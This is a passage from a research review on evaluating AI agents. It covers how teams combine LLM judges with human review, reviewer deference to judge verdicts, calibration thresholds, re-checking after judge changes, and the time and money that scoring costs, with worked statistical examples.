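When someone accepts an agent's work, that is evidence that the work is useful to that person in that setting, which neither a test suite nor a general rubric measures directly. Acceptance also depends on the reviewer's taste, habits and available time. Taste is sometimes relevant to quality. A patch that ignores a project's consistent style makes the project harder to maintain, even if the same patch would be fine elsewhere. But a researcher's preference for a familiar method, or a tired maintainer's quick approval, is weak evidence about the agent.

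Using paid reviewers who don't know where the work came from, as METR's study did, reduces the influence of trust and workload on their verdicts. Recording the reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts helps separate faults in the work from personal preferences. Letting agents revise their work would also bring the test closer to how people collaborate, but the evaluator would then have to count the reviewer's help as part of the effort the work required.

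METR used previously merged patches to measure how often reviewers reject work that somebody once accepted. Adding patches with known faults would also show how often they accept bad work. With both error rates, an evaluator could correct the acceptance rate in the same way as a judge's score.

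## Survey and case reports: how teams build a combined protocol

### What teams report doing

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Their main analysis covers the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 31 of these respondents said how they evaluate their agents. They could choose several methods.

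| Method | Share of the 31 | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 74% | 23 |
| Judges and other model-based checks | 52% | 16 |
| Rule checks | 42% | 13 |
| Model-based checks together with human review | 39% | 12 |

Three quarters of the teams that used a judge therefore also used human review. With so few answers, the 74% is compatible with a true share between about 57% and 86%. Pan and colleagues describe these teams as depending primarily on human evaluation, but the teams reported which methods they had in place, not which they relied on most. The categories were also broad. Human review included users who check citations, and model-based checks included comparing one model's answers to the same question asked several times.

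*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites another survey, in which 92% of teams ran judges in the pipelines that test and release their software. Differences in who answered and what counted as a judge could explain much of the gap between the surveys.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. One agent handles insurance claims, where a mistake may become visible only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. All the interviewed teams that used judges combined them with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases plus a random share of the high-confidence ones to find those where the judge was confident but wrong.

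The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't establish how well these methods work. A team that reports using both a judge and human review might have people read every run or only ten runs a month. The survey did not measure judges' error rates, reviewers' agreement with one another, or whether reviewers saw the judge's verdict first. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and events, and companies could decline to take part. They advise against treating the shares as fixed estimates of how common each method is, and are working on direct audits of deployed systems.

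### ChatDRex: two scores for the same answers

Süwer and colleagues scored ChatDRex, their drug-repurposing agent, in three layers. Tool accuracy measures whether the agent chose the right tool, call accuracy whether it called the tool correctly, and answer accuracy whether its final text reflected what the tool returned. They generated 100 questions for each of four tools and another 174 for the biomedical database.

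| Component | Tool accuracy | Call accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOnD (finds connected genes) | 1.00 | 0.96 | not scored |
| TrustRank (ranks drugs) | 1.00 | 0.98 | not scored |
| Closeness Centrality (ranks drugs) | 0.99 | 0.95 | not scored |
| DIGEST (tests for shared function) | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 by experts, 0.29 by the judge |
| Database queries | not scored | 0.74 (F1) | 0.83 |

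The scores for choosing a tool are probably too high, because the questions contained keywords that pointed to the intended tool, and a physician might not use those words. The database questions may also be easier than real ones. One model wrote them, a second turned them into queries, and a third checked that each query matched its question. The process discarded any query that failed or returned nothing, which would tend to remove questions that are hard to turn into queries.

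DIGEST's output needs more interpretation than any other tool's because the agent has to explain statistical results in ordinary language. Experts accepted 68% of these explanations, while the judge accepted 29%. Süwer and colleagues conclude that the judge penalized answers whose underlying information was correct, and that people need to verify DIGEST explanations.

These two rates limit how closely the judge could have matched the experts. Out of every 100 answers, the experts passed 68 and the judge passed 29, so the two disagreed on at least 39% of the answers, and κ was at most 0.32. If the experts were right, the judge's sensitivity was at most 43%, since it passed no more than 29 of the 68 good answers. Its specificity could be anywhere from 9% to 100%, because the rates don't show which answers it passed.

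Readers can't easily assess whether the experts were right. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many experts scored the answers, how well they agreed, whether they had helped build the system, or whether they had seen the judge's verdicts. The scoring criteria and the model used as the judge are also missing from both. The supplement's evaluation section covers only the database questions. The experts may have scored only factual correctness while the judge also scored completeness, in which case different standards would explain part of the gap.

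Süwer and colleagues did not score answers based on DIAMOnD, on the grounds that the agent passes on the tool's results without interpreting them. But the agent does interpret these results in their example conversations, and its interpretations conflict. In a conversation about colorectal cancer, it interprets a higher DIAMOnD score as meaning that a gene is more tightly connected to the starting genes, but in one about Huntington's disease, it interprets a lower score that way.

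The Huntington's conversation contains a more serious error. TrustRank listed drugs by their identifiers in DrugBank, a public database, and the user asked for research on them. The agent identified DB00289 and DB00472 as nivolumab and pembrolizumab, two cancer immunotherapies, and summarized cancer trials. These identifiers belong to atomoxetine, a medicine for attention deficit disorder, and fluoxetine, an antidepressant. The evaluation left out the literature search on the grounds that its search engine is well established, but the error came from the agent.

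### Nine steps, and which ones ChatDRex took

The case reports and statistical results suggest an order for the steps in a combined protocol. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence against a simpler one, so the argument for it relies on evidence about individual steps.

| Step | What the ChatDRex evaluation reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Split the task into checkable and interpretive parts | Done for tools and the database, not for literature summaries |
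| 2. Put rule checks first, and let no judge overrule them | Partly done, with separate scores for each layer |
| 3. Write criteria and pilot them | Not reported |
| 4. Have at least two blinded people label a stratified sample | Experts scored answers, but their number, blinding and sampling are not reported |
| 5. Measure agreement before people settle their differences | Not reported |
| 6. Tune the judge on one set of labels and test it on another | Not reported |
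| 7. Correct the judge's estimate | Not done, but both scores are published |
| 8. Send doubtful cases to people | Recommends manual checks of DIGEST output |
| 9. Check again when the agent, judge or task mix changes | Not reported |

The first step works best on individual claims. In the Huntington's conversation, the agent reports a p-value of 0.019 for shared biological processes and concludes that the genes may play a coordinated role in immunity and cellular stress. Code can confirm that the p-value matches DIGEST's output and that every gene and drug name matches its identifier. Checking the drug names would have caught the antidepressant error. An expert still has to decide whether the p-value supports the conclusion.

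Rule checks should come first because a judge can pass a fluent answer despite a factual failure. In Im's airline experiment, annotators scored task correctness, policy compliance and database changes separately. The original judge passed every forbidden change that the database check had caught. A judge's pass should therefore never override a failed rule check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which draws mostly on legal and commercial document review in production, similarly argues for using fixed checks alongside judges.

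Rule checks also reject valid work, as happened with the one that required the exact words "Acadia National Park". A team should limit them to facts and prohibitions that hold for every acceptable answer. When a check seems wrong, a person can overrule it and fix the rule so the mistake doesn't recur.

### Criteria that shift as people grade

The interpretive parts need written criteria, but people often don't know their criteria until they have read some outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners checked the names of people, companies and other things that GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted from 100 tweets. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, turns each one into code or a prompt for an LLM judge, and keeps the versions that best match the user's own grades.

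The participants' criteria changed in two ways, which the study calls criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of fault. Five also reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this of only most items.

Drift damages the labels that a team later uses to test its judge. If a rater applies the strict version to the first 30 outputs and the loose version to the next 30, even a perfect judge will seem to make mistakes. Trying to be consistent doesn't solve this, because labels chosen only to match earlier ones are more reliable but less valid. One participant twice described giving a bad grade for this reason, without believing the output was bad.

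People can also agree on the wording of a criterion while meaning different things. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags. One thought that "Nike" should not appear in the output if the tweet contained only "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" to appear without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which searched for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. More grading could not fix this because every version of the code that EvalGen proposed looked only for the symbol.

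Raters may loosen a criterion because they understand the task better or because they have become used to the agent's faults. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that criteria may never settle completely, because they depend on the outputs people see. Its sessions allowed at most 40 minutes on a simple task, so they can't show how long criteria would keep changing among experts doing familiar work. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts also made their criteria more descriptive while reviewing a chatbot's answers. However, they saw the judge's ratings beside the answers, which may have influenced some of the changes.

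The practical response is to grade some outputs before finalizing the criteria. One participant in the EvalGen study thought everyone should look at 20 examples first. For ChatDRex, two experts could each grade 20 or 30 explanations, including some from another agent, and write down a reason for each one they fail. They would then compare reasons, rewrite the criteria and finalize them before labeling the real sample. "Explains the statistics correctly" might become "does not call a result significant when its p-value is above 0.05" and "says when a finding is only exploratory". If the team changes a criterion later, it needs to regrade the affected outputs or stop using their labels.

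The judge may not follow a revised criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% flipped for answers written by a Gemma model, and 32.2% for answers written by a Llama model. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall. A team can run the same test on its own judge by reversing a few criteria by hand.

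### Reviewers who defer to the judge

Reviewers who are shown the judge's verdict and asked to correct it may simply accept it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to mark which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York. Five people labeled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model.

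| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that most of the five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score when the people's majority is the key | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 comparison used suggestions shown as plain text, while the ranges cover three ways of showing them. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its score rose because the people who made the answer key had seen those labels. The same thing happened with Llama 3.1, whose F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

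The suggestions didn't save time either, although part of the extra time may have been spent answering a question about how useful they were. People who saw the suggestions felt more confident and agreed with one another more, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement between raters would have judged the influenced labels to be better. The suggestions also changed the findings. The majority found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

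Some of the added labels may have been correct ones that people had overlooked. But a team can't use labels to test a model if the model helped to choose them. The annotators were also crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would defer as much. Broader evidence suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, in settings including aviation and medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength depends on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

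Statistical correction also fails when reviewers defer to the judge. In the earlier worked example, the judge gave a pass rate of 67.5% when the true rate was 50%, and the human labels showed an average error of 17.5 points to subtract. If reviewers see the verdicts and give way in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the labels show an error of only 8.75 points, and the corrected rate is about 59%. Collecting more labels in the same way would reduce the uncertainty around this figure but not its bias.

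The simplest protection is to hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research in which deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Adding the judge's explanation is a less dependable approach because, according to the same summary, explanations can increase over-reliance. They help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, which is often not the case for expert interpretation. A team that wants reviewers to benefit from the judge's reasoning can show it after the first decision, keep both decisions and use only the first to measure the judge's errors.

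Judges also need to be kept from seeing one another's verdicts, because a judge that has seen an earlier verdict is not an independent check on it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which a judge with access to the agent's environment checked a database migration, confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, and scored the run 0.99. After reading a false note from an earlier "expert" screening, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

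### Drawing the sample and measuring agreement

A stratified sample takes a set number of outputs from each of several groups so that it includes rare but important cases. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) used a random 5% sample (198 answers), stratified by domain and by the user attribute under study. Each answer received three ratings made independently of one another, but four of the five raters were not independent of the project because they co-wrote the study.

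For ChatDRex, a team might group the DIGEST answers by the judge's verdict. Suppose it has 100 answers, of which the judge passed 29 and failed 71, and labels 20 from each group. Experts accept 18 of the 20 that the judge passed and 12 of the 20 that it failed. The raw acceptance rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, but this gives too much weight to the smaller group. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

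0.29 × 18/20 + 0.71 × 12/20 = 0.69

This already corrects the judge's 29%, using the judge only to form the groups.

Each answer in the sample needs at least two raters who work separately. Their agreement is informative only if the team calculates it before the raters discuss their differences, because the discussion is meant to bring them into agreement. The original labels are worth keeping even if the team later settles on a single label for each answer.

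In the validation study for *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that do legal research, three attorneys scored 341 rubric items from 45 answers. On average, an attorney matched the majority on 83.4% of the items, but each attorney's own vote counts toward the majority, which raises this figure. If all three scored every item, they must have split two to one on about half of them, because each such split lowers the average match on that item to two thirds.

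When raters disagree this often, the team should find out why before it works on the judge. If the criteria are unclear, the team should run another pilot. If the raters understand the criteria and still find different verdicts reasonable, they can record every verdict they would accept, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend. ChatDRex's expert score of 0.68 would be much easier to interpret with this information. If two experts had scored every answer and disagreed on a third of them, choosing a different expert could have changed the score considerably.

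### Tuning a judge and testing it on new labels

The team can use the labels to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a typical loop, which ran for six rounds. The judge scores items that experts have already scored. The team then measures how far apart the scores are, studies the mismatches, changes the prompt and repeats the process. As Arawjo recommends, the team should use separate labels for tuning and for the final test. All runs of one task should go into the same set, because a judge tuned on one run has effectively seen the others.

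Changing an LLM judge's model may improve its agreement with human labels more than changing its prompt. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined a judge in a telecom system that turns questions into database queries. The deployed judge, GPT-4o mini, had a κ of 0.04 with human labels. Better prompts raised κ to at most 0.37, while a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 0.72. The researchers did all the labeling themselves, but the original judge's agreement was so close to chance that the main finding probably doesn't depend on their labeling standards.

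The best judge depends on what it will be used for. *Legal Research Bench* compared three judges whose κ with the attorney majority was nearly the same, from 0.708 to 0.726. It chose GPT-5.4 because its pass rate was closest to the attorneys' and its errors were the most balanced, with 5.6% false passes and 7.0% false fails. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, instead adjusted its judges until they were at least as strict as the majority of human reviewers. Those judges filtered newly generated tasks, where discarding a good task does little harm but keeping a bad one damages the benchmark.

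After testing, the team corrects the judge's score with the human labels, using one of the methods described earlier. In ChatDRex, the judge's sensitivity was at most 43%, so its verdicts are less informative than the experts' labels, and a corrected score would depend mostly on those labels. Improving the judge or relying on the experts alone would be better than using the judge at a larger scale.

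### Deciding which verdicts to accept

A corrected pass rate describes a whole set of runs. To decide about individual runs, a team can accept the judge's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and send the other runs to people. The threshold is difficult to choose. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for setting it that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people.

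The team first picks α, the highest share of accepted verdicts that people may disagree with, and δ, the chance it will tolerate that the guarantee fails. It then needs a calibration set and a confidence score for each verdict. Starting from a very high threshold λ, it does the following:

1. Keep only the verdicts with confidence of at least λ.
2. Count how many of them disagree with the human majority.
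3. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. This is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability δ.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower λ slightly and repeat. Otherwise stop, and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose a team has 500 labeled outputs and sets both α and δ to 10%.

| Threshold λ | Verdicts kept | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
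|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The team would choose 0.90, because at 0.80 the true disagreement rate could plausibly exceed 10%, even though the observed rate is lower. At 0.90, the judge would decide about 40% of new outputs, and people would decide the rest. At least 90% of the judge's decisions would match the human majority, unless the calibration set was among the 10% for which the bound fails. The method needs at least 22 verdicts, because with fewer, even perfect agreement would leave the upper bound above 10%.

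The guarantee holds however the team measures confidence, but a poor measure sends more cases to people. Jung and colleagues found that judges were overconfident, whether they stated their confidence or the researchers read it from the model's probabilities. Their alternative, called simulated annotators, prompts the judge several times, each time with a few example ratings from a different person, and averages the results. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. With GPT-4 Turbo on one set of chatbot answers, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095.

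They also arranged three judges in a cascade, where a cheap model decides the cases in which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a stronger one. The next table shows results on Chatbot Arena comparisons with a target of 85% agreement. They ran each method 1,000 times, each time with a new random calibration set of 500 labels.

| How the threshold was set | Cases decided by judges | Trials that met the target |
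|---|---|---|
| No threshold, GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4's confidence taken at face value | 95% | 0.1% |
| Observed disagreement below 15%, GPT-4 only | 61% | 54% |
| Upper bound below 15%, cascade | 63% | 91% |

Most of the improvement in the last column comes from using an upper bound instead of the observed rate, and the cascade kept the share of automated decisions from falling. The mathematics doesn't depend on the model, but the 63% is weak evidence about agents because the models are old and the task was to choose between chatbot answers.

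The procedure's usefulness depends on which guarantee the team chooses. If an agent has a 90% pass rate, a judge that confidently passes every run would satisfy a 90% guarantee without catching any bad runs. A team that worries about false passes should apply the procedure only to the judge's passes and limit the share that people would fail. To keep that share below 5%, again with δ at 10%, the team needs at least 45 human-labeled passes, none of them false. ChatDRex's judge passed 29% of DIGEST answers, so a simple random sample would need about 155 labels to include 45 passes.

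The guarantee also refers to the majority label, with its weaknesses, and holds only if new cases resemble the calibration set. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, more than 90% of the trials still met the target, but all the answers came from the same website. For agent runs, changes to the agent have sometimes made earlier error rates misleading.

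Disagreement between judges is a simpler signal of doubt. In the telecom system, accepting a verdict only when three strong judges all agreed left about 10% of cases for people to review, and κ on the rest was 0.79. This method has no guarantee and misses errors that all the judges share. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) also recommends calling in a clinician when judges disagree or have low confidence, but notes that most of the evidence on medical judges comes from archived cases, not from care in progress.

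Escalated cases are often hard for people too. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, an average of 90% of raters chose the majority answer on cases the judges decided, compared with 82% on cases the judges declined. Sending a doubtful case to one expert may only replace the judge's uncertain verdict with a person's. These cases benefit most from a second reviewer or the option to record that both verdicts are reasonable.

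### Checking again after a change

A protocol that works at first may become misleading within months. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The supplier of one judge model upgraded it, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team spent time investigating before it could confirm that the judge, not the product, had changed.

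A team can identify this kind of problem quickly if it keeps a fixed set of outputs with human labels. If the old and new judges score the same stored outputs differently, the cause must be the judge. The team should also record the exact version of the judge model. Some suppliers don't offer dated versions and may change the model without notice, so teams that use them can rescore the stored set on a schedule.

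MagicSchool's judges also raised far too many alarms. A different judge re-examined 140,000 failures and did not confirm 94% of them. In response, the team chose a judge model for each criterion, rewrote criteria so that only clear and serious faults counted, and flagged an output only if the same judge failed it every time in up to five runs. On a set of 2,482 test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number that proved correct rose from 24 to 43.

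Requiring every run to return a fail reduces false fails but increases false passes. If a judge catches a certain kind of fault 90% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all catch it only 59% of the time. To guard against this, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the revised judges caught every one. But the team designed these examples to be unambiguous, so they don't show how many subtler faults the judges now miss. Rohlfs and colleagues did not validate the judges against independent human labels. Having teachers label a random sample of unflagged outputs would show how often the judges miss faults.

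A team needs fresh labels after changing the agent's model, prompt or tools, even if it has stored outputs. It also needs them when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent and judge stay the same. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* found that a simple correction worked well for retail calls, where judge and human scores correlated above 0.9, but recommends setting corrections separately for each domain and each quality. It also found that the judges differed most from people on safety measures, and recommends human validation for those measures. If ChatDRex's users moved from asking for lists of genes to asking for explanations, its overall accuracy would fall and its judge would become less trustworthy, even though the system hadn't changed.

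## What the protocols cost in time and money

A protocol that needs fresh labels after every change to the agent is useful only to a team that can pay for them. Published studies report the resources they used in many units, including hours per question, dollars per benchmark and tokens per idea. Converting these to amounts per scored output makes them easier to compare, although outputs range from short replies to reports scored on hundreds of criteria.

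### The price of one scored output

The experts in *EuroExec* took about five hours to grade the six answers to one question, or 50 minutes per answer. Two experts graded the answers to each of the 413 questions, which comes to about 4,130 hours (413 × 2 × 5). Work on agents can take just as long. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), experienced engineers compared pairs of evaluation plans and their accompanying code, using the agent's source code and transcripts. Each comparison took 68 minutes on average, after two hours of training.

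Checking explicit requirements is faster. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared people with an early automated judge that could search an agent's files for evidence. Three coding agents each attempted 55 tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images at a given resolution. Three experts spent a combined 58 hours checking the results separately, or about 7 minutes per expert per run, and another 28.5 hours settling their disagreements.

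At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the experts' 86.5 hours would cost $1,297.50. The agent judge finished in two hours for $30.58, about 2.4% of that. At $100 an hour, the judge would cost 0.4% as much as the experts. But the human figure covers three people and their discussions. One expert working alone would have needed about 19 hours, or $290 at the lower wage, and the judge would have cost 11% of that. The $30.58 also excludes the cost of the human labels used to check the judge's accuracy.

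Wages vary even more than hours. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, paid 15 experts about $10 an hour and spent about $15,000, which implies 1,500 hours of work. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's time at up to $500 an hour. Looking things up also raises the cost. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) cites a rate of up to 13.5 biological traits an hour for curators labeling from a short text, but 1.84 when they had to consult the literature. At $100 an hour, labeling would cost about $7 per trait at the faster rate and $54 at the slower one.

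Judge calls usually cost cents each. Im paid about $88 to generate and judge 2,160 runs, and another $5.10 to judge them all again with the company's policy in the prompt. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, scoring 2,304 reports with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $629. *IdeaReward* (2026) estimates that scoring about 8,400 research ideas with GLM-5.2 cost 555 yuan. For training data, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that a human preference label costs $1.30 to $1.55, while a synthetic one costs 1 to 2 cents, including the conversation.

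| Source | Scorer | Output | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* | One expert | Pair of evaluation plans with code | 68 minutes |
| Arnal and colleagues | One expert | Long business answer | 50 minutes |
| Zhuge and colleagues | One expert, before discussion | Coding run | 7 minutes |
| *Human or Synthetic?* | One annotator | Choice between two answers | $1.30–1.55 |
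| *DRBench Pro* | Judge | Research report | 27 cents |
| Zhuge and colleagues | Agent judge | Coding run | 19 cents |
| *IdeaReward* | Judge | Research idea | About 1 cent |
| Im | Judge with policy, two calls | Customer-service run | 0.24 cents |

These prices cover different amounts of work. The reports that people checked in *DRBench Pro* had about 308 criteria each. If those reports are typical, 27 cents per report comes to about 0.09 cents per criterion. Zhuge and colleagues paid less per output but about 2.8 cents per requirement, roughly 30 times as much. Cheap verdicts may also be of little use. The model used for Im's quarter-cent score caught only about one in nine bad runs.

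### Generating the runs

Running the agents often costs more than judging them. Zhuge and colleagues spent $632 running three agents, about 20 times what they spent on the agent judge. Each agent's 55 runs cost $211 on average. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. The average cost of evaluating one agent ranged from $13 on a science benchmark to over $450 on Online-Mind2Web, the 300 live web tasks from Xue and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the web tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000, or $67 per task.

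More expensive agents did not reliably perform better. On those web tasks, one combination of model and agent software cost $171 and another $1,577, yet their success rates differed by only two percentage points. Commercial research agents can also strain an academic budget. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) limited its tests of them to 200 questions, and testing Gemini Deep Research still cost $200.

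Repeating runs multiplies these costs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one pass through the leaderboard's selected benchmarks costs a median of about $800 per agent, so five runs of each task would cost about $4,000. These figures use 2025 prices, and prices change quickly. OpenAI, for instance, cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release.

### How many tasks a ranking needs

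A typical sample of 100 questions was enough to rank the six models Arnal and colleagues tested, and they consider 150 more than enough. Grading only 150 questions would have taken 1,500 hours and saved about 2,630, or 64% of the total.

The published p-values imply that, with 150 questions, the difference between the two models that are hardest to separate would be significant at the 5% level in about 85% of samples. The smallest gap between models ranked next to each other was 0.13 points on the five-point rubric. Detecting a gap half that size would take about four times as many questions, which is more than the benchmark contains.

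A team doesn't know these gaps in advance, but it could grade in batches and stop once the order is clear. It would need a statistical test designed for repeated looks at the data, because checking an ordinary p-value after every batch produces too many false findings. Stopping early also makes the scores less certain. The best model solved 56.9% of the 413 questions, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. With 150 questions, the standard error would be about 4.0 points.

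Ndzomga also found that a subset of an agent benchmark's tasks predicts agents' rankings more reliably than their scores. The method keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87, whereas with random subsets it could fall to 0.54. Score predictions were much less reliable, especially for new kinds of agent software.

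The filter needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and closer to 15 for stable use. On the six benchmarks with cost data, it saves about $447 of the $723 that a full evaluation costs. A team that paid for five to ten full evaluations just to set up the filter would need to test another 8 to 16 agents to recover the money. A team can avoid this expense if published results are available for each task. The evidence comes from tasks with pass-or-fail scores, so it is unclear how well the filter works when experts grade open-ended answers. The tasks it keeps are not a random sample, so an agent's pass rate on them doesn't describe its usual work.

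### Costs outside the headline figures

Writing good tasks and criteria takes time before anyone grades an answer. *EuroExec* revised each question or its checklist about 30 times on average, until a model could no longer meet most of the checklist. That is roughly 12,000 attempts in total. The 4,000 hours cover only the grading that followed.

Settling disagreements took a third of the experts' time in the study by Zhuge and colleagues. The final labels differed from a simple majority vote on only about 61 of 1,095 requirement checks, so the discussions used about 28 minutes of expert time for each label they changed. That may be worthwhile for a safety requirement, but a majority vote would often be enough for a routine one.

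Im's $88 covers only model calls. The two annotators made 720 labels, repeated 240 of them after clarifying what counts as policy compliance, and settled 80 disagreements with written reasons. In *DRBench Pro*, people made 7,390 initial labels on 12 reports, and a third annotator resolved the conflicts. The judge costs 27 cents per report, while the initial human labels would take about ten hours per report, or 123 hours in total, even at one minute per label.

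Teams sometimes pay for runs and then have to discard the results. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for one agent's runs when they discovered that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark used to test it, and they excluded its results. Before they built shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week.

Few papers report the full cost of validation, which would include writing and piloting criteria, training raters, labeling, settling disagreements, tuning the judge and repeating the work after changes. Zhuge and colleagues give one of the more complete accounts, but their figure relies on an assumed wage and leaves out the cost of writing the tasks and developing the judge. Arnal and colleagues paid their experts a monthly stipend and report hours but no total cost. Papers therefore tend to compare the price of a judge's calls with the price of human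 grading, but a team using a judge has to pay for both.

### Dividing a budget

A team that corrects a judge with plain prediction-powered inference has to decide how many runs to label and how many to have only the judge score. The variance of its estimate is

A/m + B/n

where m is the number of labeled runs and n is the number of other runs that the judge scores. A is the variance of the judge's error on one run, and B is the variance of its verdicts. An extra dollar spent on labels reduces the variance by about A / (m² × human price), and an extra dollar spent on the judge reduces it by about B / (n² × judge price). The best division makes these equal:

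m/n = √((A × judge price) / (B × human price))

Suppose the team has $5,000, a human label costs $50 and a judge call costs 5 cents. A label would cost $50 if grading took 50 minutes and the expert earned $60 an hour. The agent's true pass rate is 50%, and the judge has the familiar sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 60%. It wrongly passes 20% of all runs and wrongly fails 2.5%, so

A = 0.225 − 0.175² = 0.194

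B = 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.219

m/n = √((0.194 × 0.05) / (0.219 × 50)) = 0.030

This is about one human label for every 34 judge scores. For $5,000, a team can buy roughly 97 labels and 3,000 judge scores, including those on the labeled runs. The standard error is then 4.6 points, compared with 5.0 if the team spends everything on 100 human labels. The exact ratio matters little, since the standard error would be 4.7 points with only 1,000 unlabeled runs for the judge to score.

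If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, A falls to 0.05 and B is 0.25. The best split is then about 93 labels and 7,000 judge scores, and the standard error falls to 2.4 points. With human labels alone, matching that precision would take about 436 labels and cost $21,800, while matching the weaker judge's standard error of 4.6 points would take 120 labels and cost $6,000.

The next table changes the judge's price and divides the $5,000 in the best way each time. It shows standard errors in percentage points.

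| Judge price per output | 95% sensitivity, 60% specificity | 95% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 cents | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 50 cents | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| $5 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

The accurate judge at $5 per output is still better than the weak judge for free. At the prices most studies report, how much a team saves therefore depends on the judge's quality. Price matters only when it approaches that of a human label, and at $5 the weak judge is worse than using people alone.

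Spending more on a judge doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people. The ordinary judge that Zhuge and colleagues tested cost $29.63, almost as much as the agent judge, but it agreed with the experts' final labels on about 70% of requirements, compared with the agent judge's 90%. Xue and colleagues made their web judge cheaper by training a small model to choose the screenshots, which cut calls to a large model from more than 100 on the longest runs to two. On three agents whose runs they had not used for training, the cheaper judge averaged 86.0% agreement with people, compared with 84.1% for the version that used o4-mini throughout.

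Few judges of open-ended work are likely to reach 95% on both sensitivity and specificity. GPT-5.6 Sol had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 70% on Im's runs. With those rates, the standard error in the example would be 5.3 points, which is worse than with people alone. PPI++, which gives a weak judge less weight, would reduce it to about 4.5 points. For the two judges in the table, at 5 cents per output, PPI++ would give standard errors of about 4.1 and 2.3 points.

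The example also assumes that the runs already exist, as they do when a team scores the logs of a live product. If each run costs $1.84 to generate, which is the leaderboard's average, the standard error with the weak judge rises to 5.4 points, higher than the 5.1 points with people alone. The accurate judge still reduces the error, to about 3.3 points.

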